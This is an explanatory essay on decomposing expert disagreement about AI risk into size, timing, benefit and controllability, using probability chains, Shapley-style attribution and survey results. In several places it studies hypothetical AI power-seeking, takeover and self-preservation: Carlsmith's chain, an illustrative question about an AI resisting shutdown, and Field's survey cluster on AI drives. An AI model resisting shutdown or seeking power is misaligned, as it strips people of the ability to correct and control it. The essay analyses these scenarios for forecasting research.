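# Separating Expert Disagreement About AI Outcomes Into Its Parts

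## What do experts disagree about when they disagree about AI?

People who study AI or its effects disagree widely about where it is heading. Some expect change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, or even human extinction, while others expect a modest rise in productivity. Public debate often reduces these views to one figure, "p(doom)", meaning a person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group worried about AI put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25%, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. These estimates differ by a factor of 250, but the figures alone don't show why.

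Structured elicitation, which collects numerical judgments from experts by a fixed, documented procedure, is one way to separate their disagreement about AI into parts. Four parts matter most: how large AI's effects will be, whether good or bad (magnitude); when a stated capability or effect will arrive (timing); whether an effect is good or bad on balance (valence); and how far people can steer, correct or limit AI systems and their effects (controllability).

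Suppose two experts, Ana and Ben, both say that AI will "transform the world". Ana expects cheap medicine and a shorter working week, delivered by systems that engineers can correct when something goes wrong, while Ben expects mass unemployment and systems that nobody can switch off. They agree about how much AI will change the world, and perhaps about when. They would give the same answer to a survey that asked only whether AI will be transformative.

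It is just as easy to mistake matching forecasts for agreement. Chloe and David, also invented, each see a 10% chance that people lose control of a very powerful AI this century, with catastrophic results. Chloe thinks such a system is 80% likely to arrive and that people would then have a 12.5% chance of losing control of it. David thinks it is 20% likely to arrive and puts the chance of then losing control at 50%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 10% in both cases. If the system did arrive, Chloe's forecast of catastrophe would rise to 12.5% and David's to 50%.

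### Turning each part into a question

Experts can't disagree usefully about a question if they each interpret it differently. An answerable question specifies a date and a measure, so people can later check who was right.

| Part | Vague question | Answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Will AI be a big deal? | What percentage of US work hours will generative AI assist in 2030? |
| Timing | When will AI match humans? | In what year will most members of a named expert panel agree that a commercial AI system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour? |
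| Valence | Will AI be good for us? | In 2046, what percentage of US adults will tell a national poll that AI has made their lives better on balance? |
| Controllability | Can we keep AI under control? | By the end of 2030, will any AI developer publicly confirm that one of its systems kept running for 24 hours after staff tried to shut it down? |

The magnitude and timing questions follow ones asked in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The valence and controllability questions are made up for illustration, and they show that making a question precise can leave out much of what people care about. A failed shutdown is only a small part of what people mean by losing control, and a poll result is at best a proxy for whether AI did good.

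A broader measure of magnitude is the Technological Richter Scale, on which the statistician Nate Silver ranks technologies by their impact on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question in which panellists assign probabilities to the levels AI might reach by 2040. The levels don't depend on whether the impact is welcome, so the scale is a fairly clean measure of size, although placing a technology on it takes more judgment than counting work hours.

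Questions about timing are ambiguous without an end date. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) reports that even some sceptics of AI risk see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years, so a sceptic and a worrier may differ mostly in the period they are considering. They may also be dating different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably changes the economy or society. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Forecasts also depend heavily on wording. In one survey of AI researchers reviewed in the same paper, the median date was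 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Valence is awkward because it mixes a forecast with a value judgment. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorting each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or an evaluation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree on two causal questions (whether the gains will spread, and whether displaced workers will recover without help from policy) and on two evaluative ones, including whether a change that is good on average calls for urgent action on behalf of those it hurts. Data could in principle settle the causal questions. Another disagreement is almost entirely evaluative. Eugenia Kuyda argues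 that conversational AI reduces loneliness. Andrew Huberman does not dispute her measurements, but he doubts that comfort from an artificial partner is the good she set out to measure.

The same work compares the views of two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, on controllability. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects capability to arrive gradually and countermeasures to keep up, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy likens permanent control of a superintelligent system to a perpetual motion machine, and stresses that an existential failure allows no second try. Their disagreement is partly about timing, since LeCun's confidence depends on gradual arrival. The four parts overlap in practice, and researchers who treat them as independent when eliciting expert views will miss the overlap.

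Some experts who seem to disagree about AI don't contradict each other. When Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions, 82% of the pairs about existential risk were incompatible, compared with only 26% of those about AI's effect on human relationships. These percentages come from language models' classifications of what guests said on one podcast. That makes them weak evidence about experts in general, but they are decent evidence that optimistic and pessimistic conclusions can be compatible.

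### Reading a forecast

Words such as "likely" make poor data because people can use the same word to mean different probabilities. Sabien's *Double Crux* retells the story of Sherman Kent, a CIA officer in the 1950s, whose analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report. When they were asked for numbers, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

In this field, a probability is a degree of belief. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing a red ball from a bag in which 30 of 100 balls are red. This definition works even for events that can happen only once. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. Checking calibration requires many questions with known answers, and there is no large set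 of past AI catastrophes to check against.

Lohn's objection to p(doom) goes deeper. A single probability runs together randomness and ignorance. Suppose a person has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star covers one face in six, so what Lohn calls Belief is 1/6. Only the two blank faces rule a star out, so its Plausibility is 4/6. Going by the visible faces alone, a reasonable probability is 1/3. Lohn would have experts report three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), their certainty that it won't (N), and their ignorance. The probability is then

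$$p = \frac{C}{C+N}.$$

An expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance gives the same 25% estimate as an expert with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and ignorance of 0.996, who admits to knowing almost nothing. The worried and sceptical groups, whose estimates differ 250-fold, could even have identical Belief in catastrophe if the sceptics had much more evidence against it. This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked those groups for the extra numbers. Lohn also concedes that the extra numbers are as hard to verify as the original one, and that the rules for combining them across experts sometimes give strange results.

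The usual summary of many experts' forecasts is the median, which has half the answers above it and half below. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median was 18%, and the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers, ran from 9% to 30%. This range measures between-forecaster disagreement, the spread between different people's central forecasts.

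Each expert also gave a low figure, with a one-in-four chance that the truth would fall below it, and a high figure, with a one-in-four chance that the truth would exceed it. The median low figure was 9% and the median high figure was 28%. This range reflects within-forecaster uncertainty, the spread in one person's own forecast. The two ranges are nearly the same but measure different things. If every expert said "18%, but it could be anything from 9% to 28%", they would all be uncertain but would agree with each other. They would disagree without any uncertainty if each were sure of a different number. Murphy and colleagues estimate that on this question uncertainty accounts for 53% of the total variation and disagreement for 47%. The split depends partly on the curves they fitted through three points per person, especially at the extremes.

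A conditional forecast assumes that some stated event happens. LEAP's panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, by the test in the table's timing row. The median expert said 80%. They then gave a year, assuming that it happened, and the median was 2050. A person who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (50% of 80%), and would reach even odds only some years later.

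Aggregation means combining several experts' judgments into one. It often improves accuracy because independent errors tend to cancel, and Murphy and colleagues note that a simple median does well across many settings. But it describes a divided panel poorly. Suppose 100 experts rate AI's effect on human welfare from −3 (terrible) to +3 (wonderful). If 50 answer +3 and 50 answer −3, the average is zero, or "neutral", a view no one on the panel holds. The average is also zero if all 100 expect AI to make little difference, or if each sees an even chance of wonderful and terrible outcomes and reports the midpoint. In that last case, even a chart of everyone's answers won't show the uncertainty, which can only be found by asking each person about the range of outcomes they expect.

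### Who gets asked

LEAP's panel is a fair sample of the people researchers usually consult. Its 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, many of whom work at think tanks. LEAP also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

AI researchers know what current systems can do and which methods look promising. This helps them most in predicting when a capability will first exist, but it doesn't extend to how fast hospitals or law firms will change their habits. Sarma and colleagues note that no expert has a track record on AGI, and they warn that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their own field. Those closest to the most advanced systems can also be hard to recruit. Of the people LEAP invited, 18% worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 8% of those who responded,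 though reweighting the answers to correct for such imbalances barely changed the results.

Economists study adoption, productivity and wages. They know, for instance, that factory electrification in the United States took decades to show up in productivity figures. But their training gives them no special insight into what the next generation of models will be able to do. Policy staff know how laws and agencies work, which helps them judge the institutional side of controllability but not the technical side, which is whether engineers can make a system do what they intend.

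Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. Most on the panel finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Unlike the other groups, they have a measured score, but they earned it largely on geopolitical questions that resolved fairly soon. Sarma and colleagues doubt that the skill carries over to unprecedented events decades away.

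The public has no technical expertise but will live with the consequences of AI. That gives its views considerable weight on valence, because engineers and economists can say what AI is likely to do to friendship or work but have no special authority on how much either is worth.

### What a crux is

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's conclusion or narrow a disagreement. For example, if someone supports school dress codes because they think the codes reduce distraction, and would change their mind if they learned otherwise, then whether dress codes reduce distraction is their crux. A "double crux" is one that two opponents share. The usage owes much to the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning workshops and whose handbook contains Sabien's chapter. Sabien presented the double crux technique as tentative and said that it had not yet been formally studied.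 Pablo, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, links the term to the older idea of a "true rejection", the objection that actually holds a critic back. Critics often raise a different objection, and answering that one doesn't change their minds.

Sarma and colleagues use "crux" more narrowly, for specific empirical questions on which different answers lead to different AI timelines. Their definition excludes values, as well as questions that matter to only one person. Whether a very powerful AI will arrive this century is a crux for David, whose estimate would rise from 10% to 50% if he learned that it would. It is hardly a crux for Chloe, who more or less expects such an AI already.

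## How can the gap between two forecasts be divided among its causes?

Chloe and David, the invented forecasters, each reached a 10% risk of catastrophe by multiplying different numbers. When two people reach different forecasts using the same steps, comparing their estimates for each step shows where the gap comes from.

One way to write a forecast of catastrophe is as a chain of three probabilities:

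$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{capable AI by 2050}) \times P(\text{control fails} \mid \text{capable AI}) \times P(\text{catastrophic result} \mid \text{both})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". A forecaster who estimates the control link assumes that capable AI has arrived, and one who estimates the last link, severity, assumes that people have also lost control of it. Severity combines magnitude with valence, since a catastrophe is an effect that is both very large and very bad. Here are two invented experts' chains:

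| | Timing | Control | Severity | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Expert B | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| A's figure divided by B's | 2 | 10 | 5 | 100 |

Real chains are often longer. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used six steps, all to happen by 2070:

| Step | Probability, given the steps above |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands the uses of power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
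| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

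Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 5%, though low and high guesses for the steps gave anything from 1% to 40%. Carlsmith's overall estimate had risen above 10% by May 2022.

A chain lets critics say exactly which step they reject, but one argument can affect several steps, which makes it harder to divide a gap between them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this idea and that its leading defences don't establish one. A reader who agreed would probably lower the probabilities of several of Carlsmith's steps, since the idea supports both the difficulty of building safe systems and the likelihood of a trillion dollars of damage.

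### Dividing a ratio

Expert A's forecast is 100 times Expert B's. Timing contributes a factor of 2, control a factor of 10 and severity a factor of 5, and multiplying these gives exactly 100. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to state each link's share:

$$\ln 100 = \ln 2 + \ln 10 + \ln 5, \qquad 4.61 \approx 0.69 + 2.30 + 1.61.$$

Timing accounts for 15% of the total, control for 50% and severity for 35%. These shares don't depend on which link comes first or on how the links are grouped. An analyst who merged control and severity into a single link would give it 85% and leave timing at 15%.

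This method has drawbacks. On a logarithmic scale, moving from 0.2% to 2% counts as much as moving from 2% to 20%, though the second move adds ten times as much risk. If Expert B had given any link a probability of zero, the ratio between the forecasts would be infinite and that link would account for all of it. The method also works only for the chance of catastrophe, because the chance of avoiding one (80% for A and 99.8% for B) isn't a product of three simple links.

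Shares make little sense when differences cancel out. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a chain with four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives ($p_1$), that it takes over the most important decisions ($p_2$), that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start ($p_3$), and, if they don't, that it fails to correct its goals when they later go wrong ($p_4$). Catastrophe can come from bad goals at the start or from uncorrected goals later, so

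$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1p_2\,[\,p_3 + (1-p_3)\,p_4\,].$$

They knew of no expert estimates for the four probabilities, so they made up illustrative values. Setting all four to 0.5 gives 19%. Setting them to 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 gives 20%. Going from the first set to the second doubles the chance of arrival but multiplies the chance of takeover by 0.6 and the bracket by 0.87. Under the logarithmic method, arrival's share of this tiny gap is nearly 1,800%, and the other shares are large and negative. In a case like this, it is better to report the factors themselves. Shares are undefined for Chloe and David, whose gap is zero.

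### Dividing percentage points

Most people think about risk in percentage points, and on that scale A and B are 19.8 points apart. One way to divide the gap is to start with B's chain, replace its numbers with A's one link at a time, and note how much each change adds. The amount attributed to each link depends heavily on the order in which the numbers are replaced.

| Order of replacement | Timing adds | Control adds | Severity adds |
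|---|---|---|---|
| Timing, control, severity | 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.0 |
| Timing, severity, control | 0.2 | 18.0 | 1.6 |
| Control, timing, severity | 2.0 | 1.8 | 16.0 |
| Control, severity, timing | 10.0 | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| Severity, timing, control | 1.0 | 18.0 | 0.8 |
| Severity, control, timing | 10.0 | 9.0 | 0.8 |
| **Average** | **3.9** | **8.7** | **7.2** |

Changing B's timing to A's always doubles the forecast. If timing changes first, the forecast rises from 0.2% to 0.4%, which is 1% of the gap. If timing changes last, the forecast rises from 10% to 20%, which is about 50% of the gap.

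Both figures are correct. The small one measures how far B's forecast would move if B accepted A's dates, and the large one measures how far A's would move if A accepted B's. A debate about timelines could therefore change A's forecast a lot and B's hardly at all. Measures of the value of information try to capture this asymmetry.

The bottom row uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. It averages each member's contribution over every order in which the team could have formed. Here it attributes about 20% of the gap to timing, 44% to control and 36% to severity. The shares always add up to the whole gap, and they don't depend on the order in which the links are considered.

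Timing's 3.9 points is an average; its actual contribution is 0.2, 1, 2 or 10 points, depending on the order of replacement. Replacing each link on its own adds only 2.8 points in total, so the other 17 points appear only when at least two links change together. Splitting those joint effects equally between the links involved is a convention that doesn't follow from either expert's beliefs. The shares also depend on how many links an analyst divides the chain into. Merging control and severity raises timing's Shapley share from 20% to 26% without any change in either expert's beliefs.

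Machine learning researchers have a similar problem when they use Shapley values to measure how much each input contributed to a model's output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that these values generally fail as explanations, except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. For two forecasters, the range from 1% to 50% is more informative than the 20% average, so an analyst who reports the average should also give the range. With a panel, there is no single pair of forecasts to compare, so researchers divide the variance of the answers instead.

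### When the links can be separated

Multiplying one person's conditional probabilities is always valid, even if the links aren't independent. Dividing a gap between two people requires more, because it means putting one person's number into the other's chain, which works only if the rest of that chain's numbers would stay the same. For example, putting B's dates into Expert A's chain works only if A would still give control failure a probability of 0.5 after accepting those dates. Both experts must also mean the same events by each link, and the chain must include every route to catastrophe that either of them counts.

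Early arrival could easily change A's view of control. Growiec and Prettner list short timelines among the reasons that making AI's goals safe will be hard, because they leave researchers little time. Carlsmith argues that when capabilities rise quickly, people get less experience with small failures before large ones arrive, society is in more upheaval, and a lead of a few months gives a developer or an AI system a bigger advantage. AI could arrive in 2030 after steady progress or in 2045 after a sudden jump, so a chain that includes only the date will miss the pace.

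Suppose that A's and B's views, in more detail, look like this:

| | Before 2035 | 2035 to 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| A's probability that capable AI arrives | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B's probability that capable AI arrives | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A's probability that control fails, if AI arrives then | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B's probability that control fails, if AI arrives then | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A's overall figure for control is still 0.5, but it is now an average weighted towards early arrival. If A accepted B's dates, the average would fall to

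$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.2}{0.4} = 0.3,$$

and A's forecast of catastrophe would fall from 20% to 6%, whereas the simple chain predicts 10%. A hasn't changed any belief about how hard AI is to control at a given date. Even the logarithmic shares now depend on the starting point: timing accounts for 26% of the ratio if A adopts B's dates, but 15% if B adopts A's.

Control and valence can overlap even more. Suppose A and B agree that AI's effects are 90% likely to be good if people keep control and 10% likely if they lose it. A puts the chance of losing control at 50%, which makes the overall chance of a good outcome 50%. B puts it at 5%, which makes the overall chance 86%. A survey with separate questions about benefit and control would record two disagreements, although A and B disagree only about the chance of losing control.

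Magnitude can also depend on control. In Growiec and Prettner's scheme, economic growth explodes only if AI takes over key decisions, because slow human decision-making would otherwise hold it back. Extinction also requires takeover. An expert who accepts the scheme and raises their estimate of the chance of takeover therefore assigns higher probabilities to both the best and the worst outcomes.

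### Testing for overlap with conditional forecasts

A survey could check for these overlaps by asking for more than one conditional forecast. For timing and control, it could ask each expert how likely control is to fail if capable AI arrives before 2035, and how likely if it arrives between 2035 and 2050. Equal answers would suggest that the expert treats timing and control as separate, while answers of 0.6 and 0.2 would show that the expert thinks control depends on timing. The average of the two answers, weighted by the probability the expert gives each period, should match the expert's overall forecast for control failing. If it doesn't, the expert has probably not thought one of these forecasts through.

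For valence, each expert similarly needs to estimate how likely AI's effects are to be good if people keep control, and how likely if they lose it. If the experts agree on both estimates but give different overall chances of a good outcome, they disagree about how likely people are to keep control.

These answers would still need careful reading, because A could give the same conditional forecast for different reasons. A might expect more failures after early arrival because engineers would have had less time to build safeguards. Or A might think early arrival would show that powerful AI is easy to build, so many careless groups could build it. The two reasons support different policies. Asking A to also assume a fixed amount of completed safety research would help to tell them apart, but it would make the survey longer and stranger.

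Some conditions are also hard to imagine from inside a person's own worldview. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* brought together the forecasters who wrote AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. They all agree that the world would not be normal if, within the next decade, companies developed and deployed AI that matched top humans at virtually everything. But in that world, Narayanan and Kapoor's own view would have failed. They could estimate how likely people would be to lose control there, but they would be forecasting with a model they don't believe, so the estimate would be a poor guide to what they would think if such AI were actually deployed.

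### Do long chains understate the risk?

In August 2015 Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee. He gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each one, and so about a 2% chance of winning the nomination. Yudkowsky, in *The multiple stage fallacy*, revisited the forecast after Trump had passed the first four. By Silver's numbers, Trump's chance should then have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

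Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people don't change their minds enough when they imagine earlier stages coming true. Anyone who had watched Trump pass four stages would have learned that he was a stronger candidate than they thought, and should have raised the odds for the last two. People also overlook alternative routes to the same outcome. And because they avoid extreme probabilities, adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely. Someone who believes that each of six steps is 95% likely should forecast 74%. If they cautiously write 80% for each step instead, the forecast falls to 26%. The same caution would push a sceptic's very low numbers up, so a chain of stages can make two people's forecasts closer than their actual beliefs.

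The case against chains is weaker than the word "fallacy" implies. One surprising election can't show that the method is generally biased. Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimates for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones and had left out other routes because they seemed much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. Carlsmith adds that a shorter argument can hide how many separate things have to happen.

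Carlsmith tried a three-step version of the argument, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is little reassurance, because Carlsmith deliberately kept the two versions consistent. A better test would give the longer version to one group of forecasters and the three-step version to another.

Carlsmith accepts that the six steps miss some routes to doom. The product of their probabilities is therefore a lower bound, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit all six. In an illustration, Growiec and Prettner set every probability to 0.5. Counting only goals that are bad from the start gives a 12.5% chance of doom, and including goals that go wrong later raises it to 19%.

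Asking for a direct forecast as well as a chain would help expose the omission. If A's chain gave 20% but A's direct forecast was 25%, the extra five points might come from a route outside the chain, such as terrorists using AI to make a weapon, or from a mistake. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, Molly (2025) describes a person who first puts an event at 10%, then revises this to 13% after thinking through how a related event would affect it. The direct forecast is the less considered one in that case, so an interviewer should ask about any mismatch before attributing it to a missing route.

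### When two people don't share a chain

Some experts may have views of how the world works that are too different to fit a common set of steps. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. In one, AI is a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can always switch off, so warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. "Control fails" is a natural step for someone who thinks of AI as an agent, but someone who thinks of it as a tool may see only people using a product badly.

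Field also found that the belief that AGI is too far away to worry about correlated strongly with other beliefs, which suggests that views on timing and control are often linked. This evidence is limited because only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and because a correlation across people doesn't show how any one person's view on control would change if they learned that AI would arrive sooner.

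The dispute over AI 2027 shows that two sides can disagree about what a link means. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic" in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and to become so capable that the other side's arguments about its limits no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a laboratory can produce AGI on its own. They think AGI depends on a system's environment as well as its design, and that building it requires slow feedback from the real world. So "capable AI by 2050" could mean a breakthrough that society must then respond to, or the end of a long period in which society has been adapting. On the second reading, many questions about control would have been answered before capable AI arrived.

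Molly recommends that people in this position forecast on each other's chains. She explains that they think in different "primitives", the basic concepts they use to build their picture of the world. One person may have a general idea of how competent institutions are and apply it to every crisis, while another judges each crisis separately. Two questions that seem redundant to the first person can both be essential to the second.

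Expert B could try filling in A's chain, and A could try B's. If the product of B's answers were close to B's direct forecast, A's chain would represent B's view reasonably well, and the two could compare their answers link by link. If the product were far from that forecast, the chain would be missing something that matters to B, and they would next need to find out what. Even if the exchange succeeded, the two chains might divide the gap differently. Most of the gap could come from control in A's chain and from how quickly businesses adopt AI in B's, and both divisions could accurately describe the same disagreement.

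### Is a probability the right thing to divide?

All these methods start with a single probability for each link, so Lohn's objection to p(doom) applies to them too. Lohn uses three numbers: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. A's 20% could stand for 0.001, 0.004 and 0.995, and B's 0.2% for 0.001, 0.499 and 0.5. The hundredfold ratio would then come entirely from B's much stronger evidence against catastrophe, and dividing the ratio among timing, control and severity would not show this.

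Whether doubt reflects ignorance or contrary evidence also matters when analysts combine forecasts. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, with no evidence against catastrophe, their combined certainty rises to 32%. If the rest is certainty that catastrophe won't happen, it is only 3% or 4%, depending on the rule the analyst uses. These rules would count the same evidence twice if both experts had relied on the same articles, so Lohn suggests a form of averaging for that case.

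Lohn notes that in the study of worried and sceptical forecasters, the worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments were useful. A chain is such an argument, so a sceptic might give a sensible probability for every link and still not trust the product of those probabilities.

Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An interviewer could ask both extra questions about each link, though that would triple the number of answers. They would be most useful for probabilities near 0.5. One expert might say 0.5 for control after weighing years of conflicting research, and another because they have no idea. Because their answers match, every method of dividing the gap would give control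 a share of zero, yet a single good experiment might change the second expert's forecast completely and barely change the first's.

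## What do expert panels say about size, timing, benefit or harm, and control?

Working out how much each part contributes to a disagreement requires forecasts for each part, ideally from the same people. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) comes closest to providing them. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the panel's experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month since June 2025. Each survey, or wave, has its own theme, such as robotics, scientific research or catastrophic risk.

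Murphy and colleagues report that experts in the first three waves spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote explanations of their forecasts that averaged 92 words. Across all the questions that let people express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from individuals' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists usually gave similar forecasts as groups, so most of the disagreement was within each profession.

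LEAP has covered size and timing in detail and, more recently, benefits and harms, but has addressed control only indirectly. Field's survey of AI experts and the analysis of podcast arguments by Koçak and colleagues provide other evidence on control.

### Size

In the first wave, panellists estimated how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on the Technological Richter Scale, dividing 100% among its levels. They answered the same question again in Wave 8, in April and May 2026. These were the average answers the second time:

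| Level AI reaches by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the rise of humans) | 11% | 8.5% |
| 9 (agriculture) | 24% | 23% |
| 8 (electricity) | 35% | 34% |
| 7 (credit cards) or lower | 30% | 34.5% |

The average expert therefore sees a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, and a 30% chance that it will rank no higher than credit cards. The level each expert thinks most likely shows roughly how divided the panel is. Among experts who took both surveys, a narrow majority of 53% thought level 8 the most likely in 2026, up from 38% in 2025.

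The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves. The experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. The public's mean rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25. Individual forecasts changed much more than these averages suggest. 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a level. Some had probably changed their minds, but others may just have answered a rather vague question differently nine months later, and two surveys aren't enough to tell which. Averaging the levels also assumes that the step from credit cards to electricity is as big as the step from electricity to agriculture.

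Experts who agree on AI's overall rank can still differ widely about particular effects. Murphy and colleagues asked what share of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from AI-discovered drugs. A quarter of the experts said more than half, and another quarter said less than 10%.

Similar forecasts can also have opposite explanations. In Wave 4, the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, about 2.6 times the 2024 level. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some panellists attributed the fast construction to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring the companies much more revenue. Even if capacity did reach 92 gigawatts, the two groups would disagree about whether it was waste or a response to demand.

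### Timing

In Wave 8, the median expert's forecast for AGI was 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2039 and a one-in-four chance that it would come after 2065, again assuming that the panel recognises it by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 2047, three years earlier, although they usually expect slightly less progress than the experts do.

The panel's nearer forecasts are easier to check. METR, a research organisation, measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Experts expected a model to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. For the end of 2026, the experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes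 for Anthropic's Mythos model. That was more than four-fifths of the way from 1.5 hours to the experts' median forecast for December.

Something similar happened in Wave 4. The median expert predicted that the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The jump was smaller than it sounds because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the four best earlier models had solved three between them. Still, the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. Their near-term capability forecasts have tended to be too slow, but shifting the 2050 date by the same proportion would be a mistake, since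 that question also depends on cost, on performance in every desk-based occupation and on what the other panellists will accept as AGI.

Some forecasters have changed their dates much faster. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, publishes regular updates, and its forecasts moved in both directions within a year:

| Update | What changed |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | A new model dated the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model |
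| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | The group's timelines became slightly shorter |
| November 2026 | All the authors now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 |

The first change appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and the second in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group counts coding as fully automated when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, comes when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

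In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that better evidence had made them somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development by much.

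Their main reason was a new estimate from METR that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. When they projected the trend forward, simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their full model, restricted to cases that matched the new estimate, gave February 2027. They published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors and could not say with confidence why the earlier model had been wrong.

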